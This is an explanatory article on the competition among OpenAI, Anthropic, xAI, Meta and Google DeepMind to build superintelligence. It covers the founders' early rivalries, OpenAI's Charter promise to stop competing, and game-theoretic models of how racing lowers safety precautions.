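# The race to superintelligence among OpenAI, xAI, Meta and their rivals

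## What superintelligence means and what the developers first promised, to 2024

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are among the companies that say they are building it, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete with them to develop the most advanced AI. By early December 2026, none of them had shown a system that fits this definition. The rivalry predates the products that made these companies famous. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 largely because they did not want Google to build superintelligence first. A group of its senior staff left in late 2020 to create Anthropic, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, set up xAI in 2023. The founders usually had a reason why their own company should control such powerful technology. OpenAI also promised in writing that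 it would stop competing with a rival under certain conditions.

### Superintelligence, AGI and recursive self-improvement

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as an intellect that far outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they don't meet this definition because they can only play chess.

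Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which limits the idea to work that people pay for. The term once mattered financially, because under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main corporate backer, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed that provision through OpenAI's public statements, concluded that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

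Recursive self-improvement is a process, while the other two terms describe levels of ability. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The process could begin before AGI, because a system could be excellent at AI research but poor at law. AGI would not guarantee it either, since slow experiments or scarce chips might still limit progress.

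An example shows how AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement differ. Suppose a government gives a system everything known about Alzheimer's disease and asks for a cure. An AGI would do the work of a good pharmaceutical company. It would read the literature, propose compounds and design trials, and it would fail about as often as good companies do. A superintelligence would find what the best specialists had missed for decades, and could outperform experts in tax law or particle physics by the same margin. Recursive self-improvement would occur if the system first designed a better version of itself, and that version designed a still better one, before returning to the disease.

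Companies often use "superintelligence" for something well short of Bostrom's definition. Since an order of 29 September 2026, the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.

### Why being first seemed to matter

Bostrom asked in the same book whether the leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Morey, in a reader's notes on the book, explains the term as superiority so great that rivals cannot effectively contest it, and adds that small early leads may compound. If one of two laboratories on the same path is six months ahead, and the ability of their systems doubles every year on whatever measure is used, the leader's system is always about 1.4 times as able as the follower's. If AI takes over the research and ability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's system 64 times as able. The argument weakens if the follower can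 quickly copy the leader's discoveries or if research still has to wait for hardware, and in 2014 nobody had useful data on either point.

A lead could also reinforce itself through money and talent. OpenAI's founders discussed this in emails that became public through the lawsuit Musk brought against the company in 2024. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months, so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. By the following year the constraint had become hardware. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, explained in June 2017 that researchers had learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most large AI models run). Big companies could already run more experiments than universities,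 and now they could run larger ones too. The smallest cluster that kept a laboratory competitive grew ten- to a hundredfold.

In July 2017, Sutskever privately estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, at a capital cost of up to $12 million, and believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI. He expected better results to attract more funding, which would pay for further progress. He also proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up. OpenAI was then a non-profit with 55 staff and would not have a popular product for another five years.

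Sutskever described the prize as a chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". In June 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had sketched how that might work. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it was unclear what that required, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide. Musk agreed. Whoever built AGI first would set the rules for everyone else, which the founders saw as a reason to be wary of others and to move quickly themselves.

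### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

The "others" were mainly DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis and two partners founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit research company with no duty to earn a return. The following February Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* brought that message to a wider public.

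Within two years the founders had the same suspicion of one another. By the summer of 2017 they had agreed that a non-profit could not raise the money they needed, and Musk wanted to run the for-profit company that would replace it. In September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so they argued against creating a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. (Tom's Hardware attributes the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to Musk, but in the email it is part of Sutskever and Brockman's description of his view.) Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough, and stopped the talks.

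OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while defending itself against Musk in a case he went on to lose, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics* reported, and its selection reflects that. Its summary quotes Musk's wish to "unequivocally have initial control" but leaves out the rest of his sentence, "but this will change quickly". He expected a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. OpenAI did, however, include passages that embarrass its own chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement in the negotiation and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation, which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also reported. The emails are poor evidence of who behaved well in 2017, but much better evidence that the founders feared control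 by somebody else, because they were not writing for the public.

Altman was still warning about control of AGI in April 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that he wrote on a personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is for no one to have the ring.

By January 2018 Musk was telling the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan for custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. In the same email, he called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and make plain that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". This was probably part principle and part positioning. Musk resigned as co-chair in February.

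### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter two months later, in April 2018, and included the idea in Brockman's email. The company wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development could turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

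It was unusual for a company to commit publicly to giving up a race it might be losing, and the trigger is more definite than in most such pledges. But the Charter leaves nearly every practical question open. It names nobody to estimate the odds, and forecasts by a laboratory's own staff, its rivals and outsiders can differ by decades. It has no test for whether a project is value-aligned, and a company founded out of distrust of the leading laboratory may find that no rival ever qualifies. It does not specify what assistance consists of (staff, chips, the models themselves), or what happens if two rivals come close at the same time or the rival does not want help. The condition applies only when somebody else is ahead, so a company that believes it is in front never has to act on it. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any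 influence.

The promise was first tested in 2019, when OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm, which limited what investors could earn, and negotiated an investment from Microsoft. A 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, reports that Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher and now chief executive of Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top. Altman agreed to the demand. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. According to the article, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman does not remember the exchange.

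Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, so the story's more colourful details call for some care, but the provision matters more. Tech Brew's summary of the article calls the promise a "merge and assist" clause, but the published Charter does not mention merging. A veto over mergers would therefore have removed the fullest form of assistance but left lesser ones, such as lending researchers or sharing safety work. On that reading, "eighty per cent" is too high. Even so, within fifteen months of making the promise, OpenAI had given an investor a say in whether it could keep it.

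OpenAI was still citing the clause in February 2023, when Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives sound. Altman (2026) set out new principles in *Our principles*, dated 26 April, under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document does not promise to stop competing or mention the Charter. Its closest equivalent is a passage in which Altman expects "periods" when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise in that it does not depend on a rival being ahead, but it does not specify what would start such a period or commit anyone to giving anything up.

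Euronews took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026 with the promise in it. OpenAI had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it. In the same post as the new principles, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gave no reason for the omission. The promise is hard to rely on, because if a rival came close to AGI and quoted it, OpenAI could point to the later document.

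### Anthropic and the release of ChatGPT

Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, promising to put safety first. Many at OpenAI took the departure as a rebuke to Altman. According to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima carried, personal grievances and disputes over power and credit also contributed to the split.

The two companies' rivalry soon led OpenAI to hurry out ChatGPT, according to a Reuters investigation of June 2026 that ran as ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) and, lightly edited, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. In early 2022 Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and kept it for safety research. OpenAI was developing a "super-assistant", and its co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. At one point managers thought of launching the assistant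 in March 2023 with GPT-4, the company's next large model. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. One person who knew of the order told Reuters that the message was suddenly "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Reuters relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman did not respond. The four sources' agreement on a date and a motive is decent evidence, but they describe a modest gain of about three and a half months, assuming the March plan would have held. ARY News suggests more broadly that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the feud. That is fair, but several companies had chatbots in the laboratory by then, and one of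 them would have released something before long. None of Reuters' sources describes a safety test that OpenAI skipped to meet the deadline. Whether shorter schedules make developers less careful has to be judged from formal models of races and later cases.

In a podcast interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic held Claude back because it was "worried that it would kick off an arms race", and that the decision was "very commercially expensive". The account flatters Anthropic, and he gave it more than three years afterwards, though the company had already written in March 2023 that it put safety research ahead of release. If both he and Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent an arms race, because a rumour of a rival product was enough to make OpenAI act. Anthropic had not announced that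 it was holding Claude back, so Altman had no way to know that no rival launch was imminent.

OpenAI also put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, and around late 2024, according to Daily Sabah, Amodei moved researchers on to "reasoning" models (which work through a problem in steps before they answer) after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Earlier, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, directors spoke to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive testified that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly". Altman was back within days, and the main result was anger among OpenAI's staff. The directors were looking for a new chief executive, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that they had the Charter in mind.

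### The newcomers of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. OpenAI, which is not a neutral source, dates the start of xAI to the same month; Musk announced the company in July. His critics concluded that he had wanted the leaders to stop while he caught up. A kinder explanation is that he wanted a pause but did not expect one, and preferred to compete if there was going to be a race. Altman had made the same argument about Google in May 2015, and Anthropic's founders had acted on something like it in 2020, so in all three cases people who feared a race added a competitor to it.

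In July 2023 OpenAI put Sutskever and a colleague, Jan Leike, in charge of a team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A month later Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing until it had built one, so that no commercial deadline could hurry the work. The plan also removes most of what outsiders could use to judge the company, since without products it has no customers to report faults and no released model for anyone to test.

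Meta, the owner of Facebook, began releasing its Llama models with open weights in 2023, meaning that anyone could download the numbers that make up the trained model and run or modify it on their own machines. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and make it as widely available as it responsibly could. In an essay that July, he argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, the same danger OpenAI's founders had named in 2015. He added that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not depend on selling access to models. Giving models away therefore cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, and it did more harm to OpenAI's business than to Meta's. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the later Llama models, and Zuckerberg said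 in an April 2024 interview that Meta would keep a model closed if its abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible.

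## Why a race could lower safety

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it feared a race without time for safety precautions. Three researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had already modeled this danger mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In their model, every team wants to avoid a disaster and none is reckless by temperament, but the winner may still take hardly any precautions. Most later work on AI races extends or disputes this model.

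### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. If the winner chose s = 0.7, there is a 30% risk of disaster.

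A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be purely financial. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival won has an e close to 1, even if it likes the people who work for that rival.

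### When the teams can see who is ahead

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D (∆ in the paper). Capability and safety share one scale, so a team that is 0.2 behind the leader in capability can make up the gap by choosing a safety level 0.2 lower than the leader's.

If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can accept defeat. The leader's system then works with probability s, which gives the runner-up an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Or the runner-up can cut its own safety to just below s − D and win, for an expected payoff of almost s − D. It gains by overtaking if

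s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore stay in front only if it keeps its safety at or below D/e. It has no reason to go lower than it must, so it chooses exactly D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can be sure of winning only if it keeps its safety level at or below 0.2, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win by setting its own safety level just under 0.4. The runner-up would then expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and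 still win, so there is no disaster.

These percentages are useful for showing what raises the danger, namely a narrow lead and a runner-up desperate not to lose. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real company's lead on this scale.

### More teams and more information

To get the danger of a race before anyone knows who will lead it, Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. They then solved the model for three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

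| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability in a field of five than in a field of two. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

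More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety would slightly improve a team's odds of winning, but it would add risk to every race the team won. If the teams can see the gap between them, the runner-up knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to respond. With two teams, µ = 2 and full enmity, the lead is too small for complete safety in three races out of four. Still, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and µ are both low.

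In 2013 the three authors thought ignorance was close to reality, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with each major release, so they know much more about one another, although they can still hide what they have not released.

The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. In this version, which is about states, public information is safer than private information unless small leads nearly always decide the race. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those that discover they are close. Since research involves a lot of luck, the warning about information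 is probably the weakest of the 2013 results.

### Products, prizes and liability

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety precautions only slow developers down. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work well in the real world. Customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files. If a better product made up for half the speed lost to precautions, a lead of 0.2 would count for as much as a lead of 0.4, and at full enmity the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. The objection is strong for faults that customers notice but much weaker for a rare catastrophe, which a product may not cause until long after it has sold well. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that customer demand or the fear of costly regulation may make safe development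 worthwhile, but warns that fierce competition can distort this calculation.

The model also has a single prize, whereas real companies sell products throughout the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into many rounds, and in each round the teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If ignoring precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, a careful team competing with a careless one still gets 40% of the market each round. This makes losing less bad, which is equivalent to lower enmity in the 2013 model. But it also tempts teams to cut corners in every round, and the advantage disappears if companies believe that the last round is worth more than all the others combined.

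In the original model, a winner that causes a disaster is no worse off than the teams that lost. If liability rules made the winner pay damages as large as the value of success, overtaking would be less attractive, because the runner-up would take on the risk of those damages along with the prize. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader could then raise its safety level to 0.7, which would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 30%. But liability only works if the company can pay and a court still exists to make it pay, so it should do more to prevent ordinary accidents than the disasters in the model.

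A long lead may not be safe either. In the 2013 model, a team with no chance of winning does no harm, because only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research, a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when their rivalry is mild but raises it when their rivalry is bitter.

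### Whether rivals could slow down together

Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, whereas companies deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to what the others do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that would make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they all gain a lot if they are careful, they all lose a lot if they are careless, each has little to lose if another cheats, and each has little to gain from cheating.

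*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such repeated choices as a game. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. If it is in between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep both firms in a race they would prefer to avoid.

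So firms may behave worst when they believe the danger is moderate or small, and what executives believe about the risk matters as much as how fierce their rivalry is. Information about a rival's progress also makes restraint easier to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 paper. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, and restraint becomes harder. Both results are plausible, because knowing a rival's position helps a team decide how far to cut safety in a single contest, but in a long one it also lets a firm check that the other has slowed down.

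Trust matters as well as visibility. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and adds the possibility that a rival will never stop. In its model, if each firm thinks this too likely, neither stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

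Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while building it, but so would a wish for attention or favourable regulation.

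*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing and cooperating would differ in the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its estimates, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance is 4.1%. Making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6%.

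Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls his numbers illustrative. He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and worked out how attractive the prize must be for them to do so. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies race this hard, but it shows why extra safety spending might be a poor substitute for time if safety knowledge builds up month by month, as Gan assumes.

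### Talk of a race, and the case for a cautious leader

Enmity and the size of a lead depend partly on what people believe, so talk can change them. If a company persuades its staff and its government that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, enmity (e) rises from 0.5 to 1. At a lead of 0.2, this raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, even if the technology stays the same. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the story of a race as a danger separate from the race itself in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that when one side races, its opponent becomes more likely to race, so a country that speeds up in self-defence may create the threat it feared.

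There is a precedent in the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the contest between the United States and China began largely as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is among companies mostly based in the United States. According to that argument, many of those who promote the fiction profit from it. Their profit is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't prove those claims false. The companies' rivalry can be dangerous even without a foreign enemy.

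The opposing argument, made when OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, is that somebody will build these systems anyway, so the most careful developer should be in front. The model gives this argument some support. At full enmity, a leader that extends its lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. In reality, a careless leader might use its lead for something other than safety, so which developer leads could matter a great deal.

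How safe the leader can be is limited by how tempted the runner-up is to overtake, which depends on the runner-up's enmity (e), or how much it minds losing. A careful company that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with e = 1 can be no safer than a careless company in the same position. It might do more good in second place, because if its own e were 0.2 or less, a leader 0.2 ahead could be completely safe. OpenAI's promise to stop competing and start assisting would have had about this effect, provided that the leader used the time well. A careful newcomer that joins just behind the leader and fights to win lowers that limit, because it narrows the lead.

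Defenders of the cautious leader can reply that rivals may follow its example. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Both results depend on rivals seeing the restraint, which OpenAI could not do when Anthropic quietly held back Claude in 2022. ControlAI, which campaigns against the race, objects in *The Race to AGI* that developers who fear that the "wrong" people will win cut corners themselves. Nearly every entrant has believed that it would be careful, so a company's belief that it will be is weak evidence that it will.

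### How to test the model on real companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe, moved one and a half steps and got a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference in behaviour between the 60% and 90% maximums. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

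Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take risks. That effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their main predictions had failed. The experiment also left out the shared disaster that is central to the theory, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

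A test on companies would need a measure of the lead, a measure of safety, and an estimate of what a company loses by falling behind. The lead is the easiest to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's records of 24 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) to study how often developers advance. For the five companies that have been at the front since 2023, the typical interval between advances ranges from about two and a half to five months. Such records show who was ahead in public, but not who had the better unreleased model. The loss from falling behind could be estimated from how many customers a company loses when a rival releases something better.

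Safety is hard to measure. Researchers would want to know when each model finished training, how long testers had before release, which planned tests the company dropped, and what share of computing power went to safety research. They could then compare each company's testing at different times. If the 2013 model is right, testing should shrink when a rival gets closer and recover when the lead widens. If safety mainly helps to sell products, a close rival should make little difference or even lead to more testing. If the problem is companies desperate to catch up, those far behind should test the least.

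Internal schedules from before and after a rival's announcement would be better evidence of whether a race reduces safety testing than a count of testing days, because automated tests save time and more capable models need more tests. Reuters' account of ChatGPT's hurried release comes close to such evidence, but it doesn't list the safety tests OpenAI would have run on the original schedule.

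## Competing visions of superintelligence in 2025

In 2025 the leading developers described what they were racing to build in essays, memos and livestreams, and most of them called it superintelligence. They disagreed about what the word meant, who would benefit from the technology and when it would arrive.

### OpenAI turns to superintelligence

In *Reflections*, a blog post that VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term. He said the company was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", with which "we can do anything else". He defined neither term, and OpenAI has used several definitions of AGI. The Charter contains one, and VentureBeat quotes another, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers,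 And AI Superintelligence* adds a third that OpenAI reportedly shared with Microsoft: AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition but not the others, so Altman's claim is hard to disprove.

Two weeks after his January post, Altman asked enthusiasts to lower their expectations. Fortune (2025) reported that some had read posts by OpenAI's staff as hints that the company had already reached superintelligence. Fortune also attributes a forecast of superintelligence within "a few thousand days" to the January post, but Altman wrote that in September 2024, in *The Intelligence Age*. Two thousand days from then would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032.

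*Reflections* made only one forecast for a particular year, that in 2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. The agents did arrive, mostly for programming, but their effect on output is harder to detect. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. Models have improved greatly since, but in November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the year's growth in output per hour at an unremarkable 2.1%. A national average can hide large gains at a few companies, so the forecast was perhaps half right.

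Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, dated 10 June: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that no system was rewriting its own code unaided. He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem by guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want in the long run, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He did not explain how anyone would know that alignment had been solved. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked him for publishing his views but objected that he was trying to persuade readers that all would be well when, by default, it would not be.

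Altman expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. The second date has not arrived, but the first forecast came true, most famously at a rival. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

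On 28 October 2025 Altman added two internal goals: an AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) offers a rough check on the first. On eight research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the test mainly measured judgement rather than the whole job. Still, few interns have better judgement than the best of 24 experts, and the industry seems to have roughly reached the level of a research intern on time. In December 2025, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* that the company now had "a shot" at its mission and was almost certain to build superintelligence within another ten years.

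### "Powerful AI" at Anthropic and AGI at Google DeepMind

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is close to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in each field rather than match them. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

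That period had begun but not ended by early December 2026. In mathematics, Claude's part in the Riemann proof fits Amodei's description well. Meeting it in "most fields" would take much more, and the best models still fail at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The top five averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly every time.

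Anthropic gave its date in a document where it asked the US government for tighter controls on chip exports and more testing of models. In his essay, Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies would get powerful AI first and use the lead to bargain with authoritarian states. An early date makes such policies more urgent, and export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The company would therefore have had reason to give an early date even if it believed a later one, although the events of 2026 weaken the suspicion that it did so.

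Google DeepMind mostly discussed AGI rather than superintelligence. Its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says it is plausible that a system at least as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks will exist by 2030. In September, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away and called some competitors' claims that their models had PhD-level intelligence "nonsense", since they could still get school mathematics wrong. The Free Press Journal (October 2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that he now expected AGI in two to three years.

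### Meta's new laboratory and the contest for researchers

Meta was behind its rivals after its Llama 4 models disappointed. On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. The new division combined all of Meta's large-model teams with a small new group working on the next generation of models. Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" and expected the small group to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, became chief AI officer and led the division with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub.

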